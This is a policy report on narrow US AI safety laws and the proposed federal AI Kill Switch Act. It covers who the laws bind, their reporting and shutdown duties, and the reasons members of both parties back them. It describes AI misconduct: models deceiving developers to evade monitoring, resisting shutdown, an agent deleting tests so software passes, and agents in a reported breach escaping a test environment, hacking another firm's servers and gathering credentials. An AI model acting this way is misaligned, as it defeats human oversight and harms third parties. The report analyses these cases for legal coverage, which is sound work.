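# Bipartisan support for narrow AI safety laws and the objection that they cost too much

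## What a narrow AI safety law is and whom it binds

A narrow AI safety law imposes a few specific duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, aimed only at preventing severe harm, such as mass death or around a billion dollars in damage. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025. In Congress, Republicans and Democrats have jointly made several proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Supporters argue that one catastrophic failure could hurt other companies as well as the public. Opponents answer that compliance is expensive and that firms would have to rebuild systems already in use. The strength of both arguments depends on whom a law binds and what it requires them to do.

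### Four features

A law is narrow if it covers few firms, gives them few duties, concerns only severe harms, and has a defined trigger, meaning a measurable threshold or event that puts a duty into effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has all four features, and its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains a fairly precise test for each.

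SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models. The term usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which is too vague for a statute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) treats the computing power used in training as a workable stand-in for capability, and California's drafters did the same. They set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used for any fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. A company that has trained a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and bears most of the duties.

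Very few companies meet both tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above the line, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen within a factor of ten below it. These are outsiders' estimates, and newer models have probably raised the count, but only a handful of firms can afford to train models on this scale.

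The threshold is crude, however. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 only partly addresses that concern. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

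The harm test is equally specific. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The act also does not cover other kinds of serious harm, such as a model leading lenders to turn away thousands of qualified borrowers.

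A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report on it. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" within a set time of its discovery. Most of the incidents on the statutory list involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

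Most AI legislation has other aims. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts New York's act with most state AI laws and bills, which deal with bias, discrimination and decisions about consumers. Such rules can reach any employer or lender that uses software to sort applicants. Other laws deal with AI and jobs, or with the use of copyrighted work in training. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest case. According to CSIS, its basic duties, including a copyright policy, begin at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and its heavier duties begin at 10^25. A "serious incident" under the European rules can be one person's death, a violation of fundamental rights or harm to the environment.

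### From developer to deployer

An AI model can reach its users through several companies. Take an AI assistant on a bank's website. A developer trained the model, and the training produced the weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who wanted to run the model elsewhere would have to copy the weights. They are stored in a data center that belongs to the developer or to a cloud host, a company that rents out computers. A software vendor builds the chat window, connects it to the bank's records and sells the package. The bank is the deployer, because it uses someone else's model in its own business.

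When a customer asks why a payment failed, the bank's site sends the question through the vendor's software to the data center, where computers run the trained model to produce an answer. Engineers call this step inference. The answer returns by the same route. The bank never holds the model's weights. If the assistant can only write replies, an employee still has to act on them. If the vendor lets the assistant refund a charge or freeze a card without asking anyone, its mistakes can move money. It is then an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself to reach a goal.

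The bank could also choose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and host it on its own servers. The developer would have no connection to the bank's copy and could not switch it off, which matters for any law that requires a shutdown capability.

A legislature can impose duties at each of these points. Developers are best placed to test a model before release. A cloud host can check who is renting its machines and cut off a customer. Vendors can restrict what an agent can access, and a deployer can keep a person in charge of refunds or check that the assistant treats customers alike. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have bound developers, operators of computing clusters and outside auditors, and would have required the cluster operators to run "know-your-customer" checks. The laws that passed bind fewer parties. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education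 (RAISE) Act bind only developers, and the Illinois act adds only the outside evaluators who examine them.

The bank in the example therefore has no duties under any of the three. As SB 53 is worded, this is true even if the bank fine-tunes the model it bought, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, computing power above the threshold. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the deployer under the act is the developer releasing its product, and the bank is a deployer only in the more common sense of the word.

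People disagree about whether the burden should fall on developers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the two usual positions. Supporters of regulating uses say that developers need freedom to experiment without licenses and extensive technical standards. Supporters of regulating models say that their approach concentrates the compliance work on developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they see fit. Carnegie thinks rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. The bank's position supports this view, since a rule on uses could mean paperwork for each new application it tries, whereas a rule on models affects it only indirectly, through the price it pays or an interruption of service.

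### The ladder of duties

Laws and bills on frontier models draw on a fairly small stock of duties, which run roughly from light to heavy.

The lightest requirement is to publish a safety plan. Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write, follow and post on its website a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must review the plan at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. The state does not dictate what the plan contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft, called this a "light-touch approach" in which developers simply explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The legislature stated in the act that the major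 developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. The change for them is that departing from their own plans now breaks the law.

State rules on incident reporting differ mainly in their deadlines. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while California and Illinois allow 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

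A shutdown capability is the technical means to slow, suspend or stop a model and cut off its users. Requiring one is a heavier demand than requiring paperwork because it concerns the system itself. SB 1047 included this requirement, which was among the bill's most controversial provisions. CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost traction, since none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. But in July, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act revived the requirement at the federal level. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

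Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as going significantly beyond the California and New York laws. Legislators in those two states had considered mandatory outside review but dropped it. The federal executive branch has since moved toward requiring outside audits without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

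The strictest kind of law requires approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill from the week of December 4, 2026, would create a licensing regime in which developers could release an advanced model only after the government approved it. This would have some precedent in current practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as effectively a formal version of that approach.

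The order is only approximate. Hashim and colleagues rate another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as stronger overall than MONITOR, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A law can also rank high on the ladder while binding very few firms, as MONITOR does. Because MONITOR demands so much of the firms it covers, a cost argument that works against it may have little force against SB 53.

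### What is in force

As of early December 2026, only California's law is in effect. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, but both take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
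| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law changed considerably after its first signing. Governor Kathy Hochul complained in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it. The amendment added California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the original version, a developer could have owed $10 million for its first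 violation and $30 million for each later one.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard, since a frontier developer will operate in all three states anyway. Levi and colleagues, at the law firm Skadden, see the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork. The table gives some support to both views. The three states agree on which companies count as large but differ on deadlines and audits, so a developer could probably write one safety plan for all of them, though it would still need to track separate reporting rules.

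Congress has not enacted a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act were all still proposals on December 4.

Any federal law would have to settle what happens to state laws. It could preempt them, which means replacing them so that developers follow only federal law on the matters it covers. Or it could set a federal floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to require more.

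Both ideas have been under discussion in 2026. A bipartisan draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A September draft in the Senate would also override them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That same month, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to set a strong floor instead. None of the three December proposals would preempt stronger state laws. California's SB 53 already lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting requirement too.

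## What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act has no general clause displacing state safety laws, so its duties would apply in addition to those in California, New York and Illinois. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

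The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is fifteen pages long and would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Much of it consists of instructions to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). What developers would have to build therefore depends partly on rules that CISA has yet to write.

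### Coverage

The bill has one test for the technology and another for the company. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the going US rate for cloud computing. The Secretary determines that rate.

The bill sets its threshold in dollars of computing, while California's act counts arithmetic operations. If cloud prices halve, a model that was just above the bill's $100 million line would fall below it. The bill also leaves open which computing counts. "Developed utilizing" could mean only the final training run, or it could also include failed runs, experiments and later fine-tuning. A developer that spent $70 million on the final run and $50 million on experiments would be covered only under the second reading. California's act avoids part of this problem by expressly counting fine-tuning.

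A "covered entity" must meet three conditions. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must make "such technology" available to third parties through a programming interface, hosted service or similar mechanism. It and its affiliates must together have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from such technology in the previous calendar year.

California's similar $500 million test counts a company's entire revenue, so a conglomerate with a small AI business could qualify as a large frontier developer under California law but still fall outside H.R. 9917.

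The phrase "such technology" is ambiguous. If it means large AI systems in general, the test counts a developer's revenue from all of its large models. If it means one particular system, the test applies to each model separately. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so the newest and most capable models would then be exempt from the bill for at least their first calendar year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that, and the first reading is more sensible, but the text allows both.

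The bill exempts companies that offer a covered technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It has no separate exemption for open-weight developers, but those that only post weights for download would probably not qualify as covered entities, because that is not obviously a "hosted service". A cloud company that ran the same model for paying customers could qualify if it earned enough from it.

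The Secretary must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In doing so, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover firms whose work could advance AI in national security, the capabilities of the technology, and how developers make model weights available, and may consider anything else that seems relevant. The bill doesn't limit how far a revision can go, so a future Secretary could try to lower the revenue test to $50 million or raise it to $5 billion.

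The bill itself defines a security incident, and changing that definition would take another act of Congress. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which incidents the bill covers, but the rulemaking clause mentions only companies and technology.

### The shutdown capability

The Secretary would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain four technical powers:

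- stopping inference;
- ending users' access;
- suspending access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shutting the technology down.

The bank assistant from the previous section shows how these measures differ. If the developer stops inference, the model stops producing answers for anyone. If it ends user access, the bank and every other customer lose the service, but the developer could still run the model. A suspension could cover only the bank's account, or all accounts that send a certain kind of request, such as repeated searches for weaknesses in other companies' software.

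The bill doesn't define "shut down" or say what it requires beyond stopping inference. This matters for agents because an agent may have started programs on other machines, and those can keep running after its model stops. CISA would have to decide in its rule whether a shutdown includes stopping those programs.

The grounds for suspending an account are broader than the name "kill switch" suggests. They include the risk of a serious incident, a violation of law, and a violation of the product's terms of service. Either the company or the Secretary can identify the account that poses the risk. This part of the bill requires only that the company be able to suspend the account, not that it do so whenever the Secretary identifies one.

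A developer could take milder steps than a full shutdown. It could slow the rate of inference, limit users' access or reduce the computing power available to the model. It could also disable one capability, suspend the system, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Switching to a backup or an earlier version could leave customers with a worse service instead of none.

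The bill says the Secretary "shall consider" basing the rule on graduated steps matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk, and must also consider whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could do both and still issue a rule with only the four basic powers. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), goes further than the text by presenting the ability to throttle a system as a requirement.

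Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. That deadline is 90 days after the one for the mandatory rule. Because the bill has no transition period, companies might have to build the shutdown capability before CISA publishes its advice on how to do it.

### Incidents and reports

A covered company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. California and Illinois ordinarily set the same deadline, but they also require reports of imminent threats within 24 hours, which H.R. 9917 does not. The reports would stay largely confidential because the bill exempts nonpublic information in them from federal and state open-records laws.

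Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided that they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately in order to find its flaws.)

One is unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Both figures are well below California's 50 casualties and $1 billion. The conduct must be unintended "by a developer or operator". Elsewhere, the bill mentions users separately from operators, so a criminal's attack using a model could count, because the developer did not intend it.

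The other three kinds do not require any harm. They are interference by any means with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

Loss of control is by far the broadest category. It occurs when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights. The bill introduces these examples with the word "including", so they do not limit the definition.

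Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Read literally, H.R. 9917 could require the agent's developer to report this to Homeland Security as a loss-of-control scenario. California's law counts a model's deception only when it comes with a materially greater catastrophic risk, but H.R. 9917 has no such filter. CISA couldn't add one in its yearly revisions, because those can't change the definition of an incident. The agency might choose not to pursue trivial cases, but developers would have to guess which cases it considered trivial.

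### Emergency orders and appeals

After a covered incident, the Secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been running), so a shutdown order would not mean deleting the model. The company would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA would check this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

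The bill requires a finding that an incident "has occurred", so a dangerous capability alone would not justify an order. Concealment or loss of control is enough, even if no one has died. Press accounts have made this power sound more preventive than it is. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described authority over models "that the government deems too dangerous", and Lieu's office referred to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

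On the facts of the sponsors' second example, Homeland Security probably could not have issued an order under H.R. 9917. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Lieu's office presents the bill as a remedy for such cases, but a weakness that researchers find is not one of the four incidents that would allow an order.

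A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must comply in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not answer in that time, the request is denied. Separately, the company has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The bill does not specify whether the court may suspend the order while it considers the case.

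### Penalties and the 30-day cure

The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability or to report an incident, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Fines would equal the $500 million revenue threshold after 250 days at the lower rate, or 25 days at the higher one.

For a company that only just meets the threshold, $500 million is a full year's revenue from the technology, while for a developer with $10 billion in such revenue it is 5 percent. A company that waited the full 48 hours to appeal and kept its model running until the Secretary decided five days later could face up to $140 million in fines.

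These are maximum fines. The Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and record, its good-faith efforts, and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. The Secretary can also issue subpoenas and refer a case to the Attorney General, who can sue.

The higher rate applies to the whole subsection on emergency orders, including the duties to preserve records and notify users. A company that shut down its model immediately but failed to notify its users could, in theory, face the $20 million rate.

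Under a separate clause, a trivial violation, or a "technical defect" that causes a violation, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a broken reporting form, but less so for a shutdown mechanism that fails when the government orders its use. The wording seems to cover both, since the clause applies to the whole section and the bill does not define "technical defect". A company that tried to obey a shutdown order but failed because of a software fault might owe nothing if it fixed the fault in time, while defying the order for 30 days could cost $600 million.

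### Three cases

A frontier developer that used $300 million of computing to build a model, sells access to it, and earned $4 billion from its models last year would be a covered entity. A rival with an equally powerful model but only $200 million in revenue would not be covered until the year after its revenue reached the threshold.

The second company is a software vendor that earned $600 million from a product built on another firm's model. The vendor operates a system that incorporates a covered technology, so it meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, because its customers use the model through a hosted product, although one could argue that the vendor offers only its own software.

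The result then depends on how much of the $600 million comes "from such technology", and the bill gives no method for dividing the revenue. If all of the product's revenue counts, the vendor is over the threshold. If only the share attributable to the model counts, that share must be at least five-sixths for the vendor to reach it. A product that does little besides pass questions to the model might have that large a share, but an accounting program with an added AI assistant would fall well short.

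In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks the bill is aimed at frontier developers and "the initial systems builders". She considers it slightly broader than the state bills for that reason, and thinks Congress may reword it to clarify its limits. She believes the main burden still falls on developers, because the model itself needs the shutdown function before anyone can build on it.

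Her point about the technology raises another problem for the vendor, which can cut off its customers and stop sending requests to the model but can't halt the model in the developer's data center. The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity". If "of" means that the company owns the technology, the vendor may have nothing to stop. If it covers any model the vendor uses, the vendor would need a power that only its supplier has. CISA could resolve this by letting the vendor comply by putting a switch on its own product.

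The third case is a hospital whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters. The hospital does not offer the chatbot to third parties. Even if it put the chatbot on a website for patients, its revenue would come from medical care rather than the model, so it would not meet the revenue test, however large it was. Bhargava reaches the same conclusion about everyday deployers and adds that they lack the technical means to build such controls into a model.

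| | Operates a large model or a system containing one | Offers it to third parties | Earned $500 million from it last year | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software vendor | Yes | Probably | Depends on how much product revenue counts | Unclear |
| Hospital | Arguably | Only if patients use it | No | No |

An order against its supplier would still affect the hospital. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that companies relying on hosted models could lose access because of a federal order as well as the provider's own decision. Under the bill, the developer must notify users "to the extent practicable" once it receives an order, so the hospital could learn of a shutdown only as it happened. Only the covered company, not the hospital, would have a right to appeal.

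### The bill and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13. That is three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source, although accounts of the bill often treat it as a response to the breach. The breach gave the sponsors their best example, but the bill fits it poorly, possibly because the draft already existed.

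The breach began during what OpenAI (2026) called "an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the episode would "fall outside the law entirely" because the bill excludes structured testing. This is a natural reading, since the agents were working on a test problem throughout and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for that purpose.

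The bill can also be read another way. It defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". Once the agents were running commands on another company's servers, nobody was controlling the environment, so their conduct there no longer met the definition. On this reading, "outside" refers to where the conduct takes place, not to whether it began during a test. The phrase "or other structured testing" weakens this reading, because the bill doesn't define it or require a controlled environment for it.

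OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives another reason to think the bill might apply. OpenAI says agents first gained unauthorized internet access and began leaving messages for one another during training runs in May and June. Training is not testing in any ordinary sense, so those earlier events could have been covered incidents even if the breach itself was not.

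The second obstacle is that most of the damage was done by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill's covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties. Strictly, that condition is part of the definition of a covered entity, and a covered technology is defined only by its computing cost. If OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, its duties might extend to every sufficiently large model it runs, including internal ones. But if the bill's phrase "such technology" means the particular model in question, the internal model is not covered.

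Even under the narrower reading, the bill would cover part of the breach, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A defender of the narrower reading could reply that the copies of Sol in the test ran with reduced safeguards and were not the product customers used.

It is also unclear which kind of incident the breach would be. It killed nobody, and access to some internal datasets and credentials doesn't obviously amount to $100 million in damage. Loss of control is the best fit, but that definition concerns unintended goals, and most of the agents were trying to solve the problem OpenAI had given them, using methods it had not allowed. However, the bill's examples of loss of control include getting around safety restrictions without permission, which concerns methods. OpenAI also found that some agents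 had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group, which looks much more like an unintended goal.

The sponsors evidently want the bill to reach such events. In August Lieu argued for passing it this year because advanced models are already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece on Lieu's website, cites the breach to make the same case and adds that Anthropic found three incidents in a review of its own cybersecurity evaluations. A court might consider such statements, but they can't replace the bill's wording. It would be safer to amend the bill so that the testing exclusion ends when a system leaves the controlled environment and the duties cover large models a company uses only internally.

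If the bill had been in force and had applied, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI became "aware" of an incident. The table lists several possible moments, drawn from OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The "message board" is the agents' improvised way of leaving notes for one another in a software store on OpenAI's network.

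| Possible start of the clock | What OpenAI knew | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access | Around mid-June |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to agents using the message board; they let the evaluation continue | July 12 |
| July 5 | The company opened a security incident after an outage | July 20 |
| July 20 | Investigators connected their agents to the Hugging Face breach | August 4 |

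The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The government would have received a report before then only under the earliest start date, which assumes that one team's knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI has acknowledged that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant the message board was. Under the latest start date, the bill would not have sped up disclosure, because OpenAI went public the next day.

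A shutdown capability might not have changed much either. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, after an alert showed that something was wrong, and later deactivated the internal model. It could have intervened weeks earlier but had not recognized the need. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to stop a model. Its definition of an incident refers to monitoring mechanisms, but the bill would not require companies to have them.

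American state laws may also be poorly equipped for events like the breach, according to assessments cited in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI). The paper notes that OpenAI reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office. Politico reports that Moran introduced a separate bill in June to create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents, so the Kill Switch Act need not be the only way to create a reporting duty.

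## Why members of both parties back narrow rules

Moran introduced his incident-reporting bill in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. He argued that people must keep control of the technology they build, the same reason he gave for the Kill Switch Act a month later. Others support narrow rules because of national security, distrust of large technology companies, or consumer protection. Supporters can back the same bill without agreeing on which of these reasons matters most, because it imposes only a short list of duties on a few developers.

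### What the supporters say they want

Rep. Nathaniel Moran wants human oversight of AI with few instructions to industry. Under his AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would designate the most capable models, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, such as theft of a model's weights or a model resisting shutdown. In his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he calls AI "a powerful engine of innovation" and says "the rule of law should apply to this new frontier". A conservative who dislikes regulators can support such a bill fairly easily, because the government learns what went wrong but doesn't tell companies how to build their models.

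Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is much more hostile to the companies. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation program. They would owe $1 million for each day they operated a model without clearance. The bill would cover few firms, but its requirements are near the strict end of the range, close to Schiff's licensing proposal.

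Senators Hawley and Blumenthal give almost the same reasons for their AI evaluation bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley complains that the risks of Big Tech's products are growing "unchecked and underreported", and says Congress must protect national security, civil liberties and labor. Blumenthal accuses AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. That July, they had also introduced a bill on consumers' data and pirated copyrighted works. Their alliance seems to rest more on a shared opinion of technology companies than on any particular theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

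Ted Lieu's reasons are closer to Moran's than to Blumenthal's. He stresses that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport. He also wants the government to have a clear legal process for handling dangerous models. His office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June.

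In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, warns that without legislation the executive branch will keep dealing with serious risks case by case, on doubtful legal authority and with no due process for the companies. This gives people who are wary of government power a reason to want a law, since officials have already shown that they will act without one.

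Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has approached AI as a consumer protection issue. Her office says she and the Republican John Thune proposed a bill in the previous Congress that would have required more transparency about AI systems that help decide who gets health care, housing or a job. She has also sponsored a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI imitations. In September 2026 she was negotiating a narrower safety bill with Republicans. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) reports that it would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm.

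Some Republicans see safety as part of competing with other countries. Erin Houchin of Indiana, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, said that the United States needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Another sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, praised the bill for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

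These differences don't follow party lines closely. Hawley has more in common with Blumenthal than with Franklin, and Moran could probably have made much of Lieu's case. But members' reasons affect how much they will ask of developers. Someone who thinks the companies are untrustworthy will see little value in a company's own safety plan and will want the government to test the model. Someone worried about falling behind China may prefer reports and audits, which don't have to delay a release.

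### Surveys of officials and the public

Research on local officials suggests that the parties disagree less about the dangers of AI than about what to do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, one in spring 2022 with 524 respondents and one a year later with 504. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The table shows the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

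| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently supported specific policies more strongly. A sponsor looking for Republican votes may therefore only need to persuade people that a particular remedy is acceptable, not that AI is risky.

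The survey is limited as evidence about Congress because local officials don't vote on federal bills, and both waves came well before agents were breaking into other companies' servers. The questions also don't isolate narrow safety laws. For example, 72 percent supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". That item combines safety with fairness, on which the parties often disagree, so it can't show whether Republicans would have preferred a rule about safety alone. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* cites a 2026 Annenberg poll of the public that found a 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little.

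### How a coalition forms

An incident usually puts AI safety on the agenda. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) observes that Congress now cooperates most often after crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack. Houchin cited the OpenAI breach when she introduced the FRONTIER Act, two days after the breach was disclosed. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the resignation as the main reason for Klobuchar's talks with Thune and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz.

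Incidents mostly help bills that already exist. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act predated the disclosure of the breach, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was almost a year old when they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote. A bill that is ready when an incident happens can get attention quickly, even if its drafters had something else in mind.

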